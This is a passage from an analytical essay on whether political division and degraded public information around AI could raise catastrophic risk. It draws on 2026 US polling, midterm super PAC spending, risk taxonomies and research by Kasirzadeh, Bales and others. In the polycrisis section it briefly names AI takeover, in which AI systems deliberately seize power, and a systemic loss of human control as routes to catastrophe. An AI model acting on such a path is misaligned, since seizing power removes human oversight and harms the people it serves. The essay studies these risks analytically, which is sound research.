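| Support mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

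The parties differ by about 20 points on the first three questions, but a majority of each gives the same answer. So on whether to regulate AI more strictly, the American public is more like the even society in the earlier blocking-vote example than the split one, where a response fails because one of two groups rejects the warning.

There is also little sign that doubt is spreading. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but that figure gives no evidence that he has persuaded many people. He may have persuaded some Republicans while other voters became more worried, which could leave the overall figure unchanged.

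The wording of the questions makes the consensus look slightly stronger than it is. The AI Policy Institute also asked about a guaranteed off switch for AI, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported, but it is hard to see why anyone would oppose an off switch with no stated drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a harder test, in which regulation had a possible downside. In April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

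People agree much less about how to regulate. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans for acting alone. A law on testing might therefore get support from both parties' voters where a treaty would not.

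They also disagree about whom to trust. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 3,600 Americans how much they trusted the US, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively, as Mahoning Matters reports. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to do so, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

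In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats used to be less sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability but are now more sceptical. The simplest explanation is that a Republican president took office in January 2025. People's answers about the government's competence may partly reflect their opinion of Trump.

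This distrust might eventually weaken regulation, but so far it hasn't stopped people from wanting more regulation. Most Americans seem to think both that AI needs stricter rules and that their government would struggle to enforce them. The distrust is also distinct from disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

A more serious difficulty is that people can hold an opinion without voting on it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites polls in which voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, seem to be an exception. They were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterms, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), and most Republicans also opposed having one nearby. But a voter who objects to noise or a higher electricity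 bill isn't necessarily asking Congress for safety tests.

All of these samples are American, so they cannot show whether the public in Europe or China agrees about AI, which would matter for any international agreement.

### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections.

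Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found from Federal Election Commission filings that the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports post-election totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

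Bores lost his primary, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him and the industry's Leading the Future had spent only $8 million to defeat him. One race isn't enough to tell what either side's money achieved. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

The networks then largely avoided close races. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million left. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

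Leading the Future's record of backing winners is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Of the 48 candidates it supported, 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future did poorly in the races where it fought hard. Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina despite more than $4.1 million from the network. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives a higher total, which includes spending by a second committee.

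Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that he will support the policies his backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of the state-level AI regulation that its funders oppose.

Some donors gave far more than these totals suggest. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million and that Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million, with most of each sum going to Republicans. Not all of this should be counted as spending on AI policy, because rich donors want other things from politicians too.

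The filings are good evidence of commercial interest, but they don't show the organised doubt that Baum described, because a record of who paid to defeat a candidate doesn't establish whether the advertisement misled anybody about AI. Evidence of that would be more likely to appear in advertising about AI policy itself, where disclosure is weakest. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can pay for such advertisements without naming its donors, as HR NEWS notes. The network also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

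### The policy record of 2026

Congress has not turned the public's agreement into law. In September 2026, Trump rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Later that month, he and executives of six companies agreed on the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety principles. The accord includes work with "independent auditors" but, as CNA points out, states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. By the time lawmakers left Washington to campaign, they had not agreed on any legislation to set guardrails.

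California, New York, Illinois and Colorado have gone further and passed binding laws on AI. California's law already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

The European Union has a binding AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which may be useful after an accident but doesn't bind any company.

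The same year produced binding rules, postponed rules and voluntary promises. If public confusion about AI were the main obstacle to regulation, rules should be stricter where people are less confused. There is no good measure of confusion for each place, but the American record fits this explanation poorly. Californians and members of Congress use the same social networks and chatbots, yet California has a law and Congress has not passed one.

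A weakness of that comparison is that the four states lean Democratic and Democrats are keener on regulation, so the states may have acted because one party could pass a law without the other. Party division would then matter after all, but it would be division between politicians, since the polls found that majorities of both parties' voters favored stricter rules.

Factual disagreement could also matter when it involves the president, who can veto legislation. If Trump sincerely believes that the warnings are a hoax, his belief could count for more than those of millions of voters. However, his usual argument against limits on AI is that they would let China get ahead.

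Rivalry with China is a plausible motive for a president, but a less plausible one for the voters in the April poll who would accept the risk of losing the lead. It also cannot be a complete explanation, because California and Brussels both have binding laws, even though many AI companies do business there and the same rivalry might worry a California governor or a Brussels official.

Commercial interest has an advantage beyond its spending, because blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. If it has a 60% chance at each stage it reaches, its overall chance is only about 22%. Opponents need to win at only one stage, so equal spending on both sides favours them. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to get past determined opposition. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made this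 point after the election.

The industry faces the same hurdle. Many in the industry want one national system that overrides state rules, while Leading the Future's opponents want states to keep the right to make their own. A national system would also take an act of Congress, so the laws in California and New York stay in place as long as Congress is stuck.

Legislative design therefore seems the best explanation for the lack of a federal law, with the president's opposition as a second barrier and commercial interest making both harder to overcome. It explains less about Europe, where legislators passed a law and then delayed part of it. The Senate's 60-vote rule can't have caused that delay. Pressure from companies might have, but the delay alone is not evidence that it did.

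Public division still plays a part, though a smaller one. A 60-vote threshold would matter much less if senators from both parties wanted the same bill, but they can't tell which bill that would be from the public's broad support for "stricter regulation". Voters who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about treaties, jobs, the environment and whether Washington should overrule the states. Better information would not necessarily resolve these ordinary political disagreements.

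The new Congress will provide a better test. Democrats won control of the House, and some of the new members wrote their states' AI laws. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members will now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. If a bill that most voters in both parties support still fails in the Senate, confusion about AI will be a poor explanation. The loop would become more plausible if voters' support for regulation fell because more of them doubted that the danger was real.

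## Whether weakened institutions can lead to catastrophe

Poorly governed AI is one of several dangers that a divided society might mishandle, along with pandemics, climate change and war. But societies often mishandle dangers, and almost none of these failures becomes a global catastrophe. The last step of the argument is therefore to explain how a disaster could become global despite everything that normally contains it. Arguing that the catastrophe would be existential also requires explaining why humanity would never recover.

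### Layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability of doing so is

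p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that prevention fails, g is the probability that the response then fails, and e is the probability that humanity then fails to recover.

Suppose, using invented numbers, a dangerous new disease has a 10% chance of breaking out, the response has a 20% chance of failing, and recovery after a failed response has a 5% chance of failing. The risk of extinction is then 10% × 20% × 5%, or 0.1%. The table shows how this risk changes if division makes the response or the recovery less reliable.

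| | Response fails | Recovery fails | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Weaker response only | 30% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Weaker recovery only | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Both weaker | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |

Weakening both layers triples the risk. Separately, the two changes would add 0.05 and 0.1 percentage points, but together they add 0.2, because each increases the effect of the other.

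A shared cause also tends to make layers fail at the same time. Suppose society is equally likely to be united or divided when the disease arrives. In a united society, response fails 10% of the time and recovery 2%. In a divided one, response fails 30% of the time and recovery 8%. The average failure rates are still 20% and 5%, but the average risk rises to 0.13%, because a society whose response has failed is probably divided, which makes its recovery more likely to fail too.

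A government that nobody believes is worse at handling almost any emergency, whereas losing a telescope that looks for asteroids raises only the risk from asteroids. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "underlying risk factors" for conditions that weaken the defences against many dangers, and their main example is bad global governance. They don't discuss public epistemics as such, but they point out that cooperation gets harder when trust falls or communication is limited.

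They use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how one event can disable the protection against another. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted planes to a second, which became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two collided on the runway.

The formula is a limited guide to the effects of division. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not study how the layers interact, and they accept that weakening one may sometimes strengthen another. Division also probably doesn't weaken all three layers equally. There is some evidence that it weakens prevention, since regulators can miss harms that nobody reports, and rather more evidence that it weakens the response, as in the pandemic. Resilience depends largely on people being scattered across the planet, some with years of stored food and others isolated for months, such as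 submarine crews, whose survival doesn't depend on whether the public trusts the health department.

Division could still weaken recovery by preventing people from preparing for it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery, and that people can start preparing for recovery before anything fails. For example, a parliament that can't agree whether a worldwide famine is possible is unlikely to pay for food reserves. This effect is plausible but untested. If division affects only the response, it raises the risk in the numerical example by half instead of tripling it.

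### Present-day AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply this kind of reasoning to AI that already exists. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT and focused mainly on the software that decides what people see on search engines and social media. They argue that this software contributes to polarisation, and that polarised voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against serious dangers. A less informed public may also be an easier target for disinformation, which erodes trust in democratic institutions.

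Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a more direct route for pandemics and climate change. The outcome depends partly on what millions of people do, and people act on what they believe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say the public's collective action can also affect the danger of nuclear war, but there they discuss rivalry between states and states' access to each other's secrets. They don't explain how the public's beliefs would matter. This gap is significant because a few officials could start a nuclear war before most people had heard of the crisis.

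Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagram the routes from present-day AI to existential risks. In their diagram, tension between states, which AI could worsen through an arms race, affects more of the risks than damaged information does, and they tentatively rank it as particularly important for future research. They acknowledge that the number of arrows in the diagram indicates little about the size of each effect. They offer a hypothesis about how AI could raise existential risk, but because they leave out almost all of AI's benefits, they can't show whether it does so overall.

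COVID-19 is the main example cited of misinformation obstructing a response, but it may be a poor guide to a much deadlier disease. People could doubt the danger of COVID-19 partly because most of those who caught it survived. If a new virus killed a third of the people it infected, few would need persuading to stay at home, so division might obstruct the response less than it did with COVID-19.

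Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a disease with a long incubation period can spread widely before anybody recognises the threat. An early response would require the public to act on experts' warnings before it could see the danger for itself. Division is therefore most likely to contribute to a catastrophe when a danger is severe but slow to become visible.

### Harms that accumulate

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, damaged information makes a major danger such as a pandemic worse. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a much smaller shock could cause the final collapse, because earlier harms from AI would already have brought society close to it.

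Kasirzadeh explains how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how parts of a network affect one another. Researchers have used it to study financial crashes and tipping points in the climate. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in one AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. It grows as other systems build on the error or feed it back. Eventually it may push the whole network past a threshold beyond which the network's behaviour changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the connected networks of the economy, politics and the military.

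An example with invented numbers shows how small harms could combine to cause a collapse. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 100, and a shock of size 55 is coming. If one harm reduces its capacity by 10, the society still survives. Five such harms reduce its capacity to 50, and it collapses. If epistemic damage is one of the five, repairing it would save the society, but so would repairing any of the others. Kasirzadeh expects the harms to amplify one another, so the society could reach the point of collapse sooner than simple addition suggests.

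Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which AI manages cities and advises people on everyday decisions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The background harms are manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights.

Kasirzadeh places epistemic insecurity among the security threats, alongside hacked household devices and AI-designed pathogens. In public life, people can hardly tell real documents from synthetic ones, and the authorities that used to verify claims are struggling to do so. Fakes also imitate trusted sources in private communication. These private fakes could be the more serious problem in an emergency, because people who distrust their government can normally still ask a friend or relative.

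Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. False stories that spread before the blackout deepen social divisions and make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario illustrates how different harms might combine, but it is a weak example of collapse from a modest shock, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms were decisive, one would have to compare the scenario with the same attack on a society without them.

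Kasirzadeh also doesn't identify what would prevent people from rebuilding after the wars, though she writes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. Her paper allows a weaker interpretation, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, and the scenario supports that interpretation better.

### A polycrisis, claim by claim

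Bales (2025) considers his argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* complementary to Kasirzadeh's, but he sets out his steps more explicitly. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to do more harm than they would separately. Bales divides his argument into three claims, which he calls HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

He assumes that in the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to keep up with it using AI tools, and nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions. He also assumes that AI quickly becomes more capable and spreads through the economy, the military and research. He doesn't defend these assumptions, but they make his argument relevant to people who doubt that a superintelligence will suddenly seize power. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. For example, he sets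 aside the possibility that AI helps defend against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales considers cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim can be true even if some of these never happen. He accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far, so his case does not depend on them having already done much damage.

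INTERACTION is the claim that these harms will be much worse together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with the others, and he describes four ways in which this could happen:

- **A broken social contract.** Unemployment and inequality create a group of people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it. The unrest weakens the state.
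- **Exhaustion.** Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little spare capacity.
- **Inaction by elites.** Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- **A degraded epistemic environment.** People believe falsehoods, distrust reliable sources and live in separate information bubbles, while the world changes too quickly for them to stay well informed. They struggle to agree on what the problems are and to solve them.

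Epistemic fragmentation corresponds to one of the four mechanisms in Bales's model, the degraded epistemic environment. INTERACTION could be true without it, because the other three mechanisms might weaken society enough. Those three may also contribute to the degraded epistemic environment. Bales suggests that inequality could alienate people and make them more receptive to disinformation, in which case correcting false claims would not address the underlying cause.

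One harm can also reduce others. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident, for example, might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully. He expects harmful interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios. This is reasonable for a study of those scenarios, but it doesn't show that harmful interactions are more common than helpful ones.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three routes to one:

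- **Extreme concentration of power.** A few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI. Disinformation and poor coordination make it harder for other institutions to stop them, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could help them stay in power.
- **Systemic loss of control.** Competition leads organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI, until people no longer steer society. This resembles what other writers call gradual disempowerment. A society with little capacity left would struggle to identify the cause of its problems or coordinate a solution.
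- **AI takeover.** AI systems seize power deliberately. They would need less skill and ambition to succeed in a society that was slow to recognise the danger and couldn't agree to act.

In all three routes, epistemic damage removes an obstacle to something else. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might also be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war, but this vulnerability is close to the centre of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument.

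Concentration of power most clearly explains how a catastrophe could become permanent. A ruler who can watch everybody and doesn't depend on human soldiers might prevent recovery indefinitely. Kasirzadeh's scenario lacks such an explanation, because recovery from a power cut is hard but nobody is necessarily trying to stop it.

Bales argues only that the model is "sufficiently plausible to call for further evaluation", and says he has not established that the risk calls for mitigation. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who consider how a space mission might fail without claiming that it will. His argument does show that the model deserves further evaluation. But a very unlikely possibility can deserve study, and Bales does not estimate how likely this one is.

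### Whether societies recover

One objection is that societies recover from division. Political hatreds fade, discredited institutions get new leaders, and people learn to recognise new kinds of lies. Humanity has survived even the collapse of civilisations.

Kasirzadeh answers the historical part of this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation. She cites COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. However, those same connections let scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines across borders, so the pandemic is also an example of recovery.

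A better reply is that even temporary division can increase the risk, because a disaster may happen before society recovers. Suppose the earlier figure of 0.1% is the risk over a century in which society stays united, and that division lasting the whole century would triple it to 0.3%. If the division lasts only 20 years, and the danger is equally likely to arise in any year, the risk is about 0.14%, which is about 40% higher than if society had stayed united.

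This reply works only for the claim that epistemic damage is a risk factor. To be an existential catastrophe in itself, the damage would have to be permanent, and recovery from past divisions is direct evidence against that.

The objection also applies more strongly to extinction than to lesser catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of human extinction, though their other consequences are strong reasons to prevent them. If the risk of extinction is tiny to begin with, it will still be tiny after tripling. But the paper also argues that a civilisation that deals well with these threats will be much better able to respond to any that could cause extinction, because it will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate.

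Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence AI could cause severe disruption doesn't establish the stronger claim that it could cause extinction or another permanent loss. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would adapt. Neither Kasirzadeh's scenario nor Bales's first two routes explains this, though a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

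### The historical record

Deeply divided states have existed for centuries, and none has caused a global collapse. Disagreements between the American political parties over COVID-19 may have caused many deaths, but the country continued to function.

This record refutes the idea that division regularly leads to global collapse, but it leaves room for a small risk. Suppose divided states have together gone through 100 decades of deep division. If each decade carried a 5% chance of global collapse, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. If the risk were 0.1% per decade, the chance of seeing none would be about 90%.

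Much of that history is also less relevant now, because before nuclear weapons a badly governed state had few ways to endanger people on the other side of the world. If engineered pathogens and powerful AI let more states and groups do so, the same degree of division becomes more dangerous. This supports Seger's view that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising.

### Whether one country's failure spreads

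Even a catastrophic failure in one country might leave others able to cope. Countries have different governments, media and languages, so they are unlikely to all lose the ability to respond at once. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience to global catastrophes, finds that the most common sources of resilience include geographic isolation, food self-sufficiency and good governance. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, and its institutions wouldn't stop working just because Americans had lost faith in their own.

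But the same review finds that no place is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe, and that even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. A country with trustworthy institutions can still run short of medicines if its suppliers fail.

The task also determines whether one failure affects everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries keep samples of a deadly virus, and that each independently has a 95% chance of preventing a leak. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. If one country becomes so dysfunctional that its chance drops to 70%, the overall chance falls to about 44%, and a leak there would endanger the other nine countries too.

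Developing a vaccine is different, because one country's success can be enough. If each of the ten countries has a 20% chance of developing one in time, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If one country can't contribute at all, the chance falls only to 87%. Fragmentation in a single country is therefore much more dangerous when every country has to contain a threat than when one country can find a solution for all of them.

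These calculations assume that countries fail independently. That assumption becomes less plausible if people everywhere get their information from the same few AI systems, since one fault could then mislead many countries at once. However, this danger comes from homogenisation and would exist even if no country were internally divided.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

Another objection is that no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Its defenders can attribute a collapse after a shock to accumulated harms, and if society survives, they can say it had not yet reached the threshold.

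Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures described in this debate, and that researchers can only assess how plausible they are. They mainly criticize the idea of an AI that escapes human control, and want researchers to pay more attention to infrastructure, politics and the power of technology companies. Kasirzadeh and Bales discuss these subjects, but that doesn't make their predictions of catastrophe easier to test.

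Kasirzadeh responds to the related objection that the accumulation of harms is too complex to track. She regards this complexity as an advantage because it reflects how AI actually affects the world, and she proposes monitoring for early warning signs and running computer simulations. A realistic picture is preferable to a simple but false one, but complexity alone is not evidence that society is approaching a threshold. She accepts that researchers still have to work out which warning signs to look for and how to set a threshold.

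A more convincing reply is that researchers can test parts of the argument even though they can't safely test its final step, permanent collapse. For example, if divided societies are losing resilience, they should take longer to recover from comparable storms, cyberattacks or epidemics than they used to, and longer than similar societies that are less divided. If careful comparisons found no such difference, that would count against both Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and Bales's INTERACTION. Finding one would support the claim that division weakens a society, but not the much larger claim that it could lead to permanent collapse.

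### When strong institutions are the danger

Strong institutions can be dangerous as well as weak ones. A well-organised state can build an arsenal of biological weapons or suppress its critics more effectively than a disorganised one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that AI surveillance could help create a repressive regime that never falls, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. In that case, the state's ability to carry out its decisions would make the outcome permanent. Some division might protect people if it stopped a would-be dictator from gaining control of every institution.

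International coordination has a similar drawback. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who favour better global governance, note that coordination can make countries more dependent on one another, and that poorly managed dependence increases the chance that a failure spreads.

One reply is that institutional capacity includes detecting problems as well as carrying out decisions. A dictatorship that punishes bad news may be excellent at enforcing a quarantine but terrible at finding out that it needs one. A powerful surveillance state can therefore have little of the capacity that matters most here. The reply is sound, but it narrows the claim to one about institutions that can't notice and correct their mistakes, including some that are otherwise powerful.

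In a second reply, also in a footnote, Bales suggests that AI might first weaken a state, which could allow authoritarians to seize power and then use AI to make the state stronger than before. If so, division might protect people from an ambitious government for a while but later help someone worse replace it.

### Which role each argument supports

The role of epistemic damage differs among the four arguments. The table compares them using the three roles introduced at the beginning: a direct cause of catastrophe, a risk factor for one, or part of the catastrophe itself.

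| Argument | Direct cause | Risk factor | Part of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | No | Yes, if it weakens several layers | Only if society permanently loses the ability to adapt |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | No | Yes, mainly for pandemics and climate change | They mention this view but do not argue for it |
| Kasirzadeh | No, a cyberattack is the trigger | Yes | Yes, as one of several accumulating harms |
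| Bales | No | Yes, mainly for catastrophes involving AI | Possibly, but lost control or concentrated power does most of the harm |

None of them supports the role of direct cause. Something else always starts the final disaster or makes it permanent.

All four sources support the view that division is a risk factor, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support it only if we also assume that division weakens the layers they describe. This view also withstands the objections best, because it doesn't require division to be permanent or to affect every country. It doesn't settle how large the effect is. Division might triple the risk from a danger that experts struggle to communicate but barely change the risk from one that everybody can see.

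The case for treating epistemic damage as part of the catastrophe is weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that some scholars, including Herbert Lin, regard threats to information as existential in their own right because they could lead to a world in which truth no longer means anything. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which humanity adopts a social structure that leaves it unable to adapt to new circumstances and dies out hundreds or thousands of years later as a result.

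A permanent inability to correct errors would fit that description. But in their account it leads to extinction only because society eventually meets circumstances to which it can't adapt, so it still works much like an extreme risk factor. Whether it would be a catastrophe even if those circumstances never arose depends partly on what makes a future worth having. It also depends on whether society could lose the ability to correct errors permanently, which these arguments explain least.

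## How the pathway compares with other societal-scale risks

Lists of AI risks rarely have an obvious place for a risk factor. A list with separate entries for pandemics, cyberattacks and degraded public epistemics puts a condition alongside the disasters it makes worse, like a table of causes of death that lists both high blood pressure and strokes. How important degraded public epistemics looks therefore depends on both the evidence and how the list is organized.

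### Four classifications

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 list of eight hazards included eroded epistemics as a separate entry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which they wrote with Thomas Woodside, uses only four categories: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It treats persuasive AI and the damage it does to shared beliefs as one part of malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, the deliberate release of harmful AI agents, and the concentration of power. Nothing had happened since 2022 to make the danger look smaller, and the release of ChatGPT had probably made it look bigger. But the new categories describe how a catastrophe starts, so they have no natural place for a danger that mostly causes harm through other dangers.

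*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability, meaning whose actions caused the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Its six types are harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, effects bigger than a product's makers expected, effects worse than they expected, harm that a company knowingly tolerates, AI used as a weapon by criminals, and AI used as a weapon by states. The types don't depend on the kind of harm, so damage to public epistemics could fall under any of them.

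The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of them by subject into 24 categories (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The category closest to fragmentation is "loss of consensus reality", which covers personalised AI misinformation that shows people only what matches their existing beliefs. AI's accidental errors fall under "false information", propaganda under malicious actors, overreliance on chatbots under human-computer interaction, and governance failure under socioeconomic harm. The four links of the argument are therefore spread across several categories, none of which contains the whole chain.

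PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the repository, lists 22 records under loss of consensus reality, about 1% of the total. That share reflects how people who write about AI risk divide up their subject and doesn't measure how dangerous the risk is.

The records in this small category also differ considerably. One covers the risk that worse epistemic processes would make pandemics and climate change harder to deal with, which is the risk-factor argument (PromptRiskDB). Another includes the danger that AI assistants will homogenise the information people encounter, which is the opposite of fragmentation (PromptRiskDB). The repository labels both causes as human, but the first as unintentional and the second as intentional. The two records would therefore fall under different types in Critch and Russell's taxonomy.

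The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers influence and manipulation under malicious use, and the weakening of people's critical thinking under risks to human autonomy, which it treats as systemic. Both topics mainly concern effects on individuals, not on a population as a whole.

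Two earlier examples show how much the sorting principle matters. In one, two neighbours ask sycophantic chatbots about a vaccine, and each gets an answer that leans toward what they already believe. In the other, a hostile state runs a swarm of fake accounts. The table shows where each example would probably go.

| Classification | Sycophantic chatbots | State-run swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | AI race, if companies flatter users to win customers | Malicious use |
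| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or knowingly tolerated | Weapon used by a state |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Loss of consensus reality | Disinformation, surveillance and influence |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Risks to human autonomy | Influence and manipulation |

The swarm fits easily into every classification scheme because someone uses it to deceive people. The chatbots are harder to classify because nobody involved wants to deceive anyone, and a reader who looked only under malicious use would miss them. Yet they may do more to divide people, because they already have an audience.

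Each scheme suits a different purpose. A court deciding who should pay for a harm needs to know who is accountable, while a health ministry planning for the next epidemic needs to know what could go wrong. But none of the four separates dangers that cause catastrophes from conditions that make catastrophes more likely.

### What 272 experts feared

The repository's 24 categories also formed the questionnaire for the expert survey whose definition of "catastrophic" appeared at the beginning. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

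One question asked every expert which three of the 24 risks worried them most over the following five years.

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Loss of consensus reality received more than the 12.5% each risk would have received if the experts had chosen at random. With a few hundred respondents, the five-point gap between it and weapons could easily be due to chance.

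The ranking also depends on how the repository divides its subject into categories. If it had combined disinformation and loss of consensus reality, and the experts had otherwise chosen as they did, between 22.1% and 43.7% of them would have picked the combined category, depending on how many had picked both. That category would have ranked first unless nearly four-fifths of those who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. However, also combining weapons with dangerous capabilities could have kept weapons in first place.

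The experts then estimated the severity of each risk they said they knew about by distributing 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning realistic and cost-effective measures.

The experts gave false information a mean probability of 12.8% of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Only 71 of them claimed expertise in this category. It covers errors that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk from propaganda or fragmentation.

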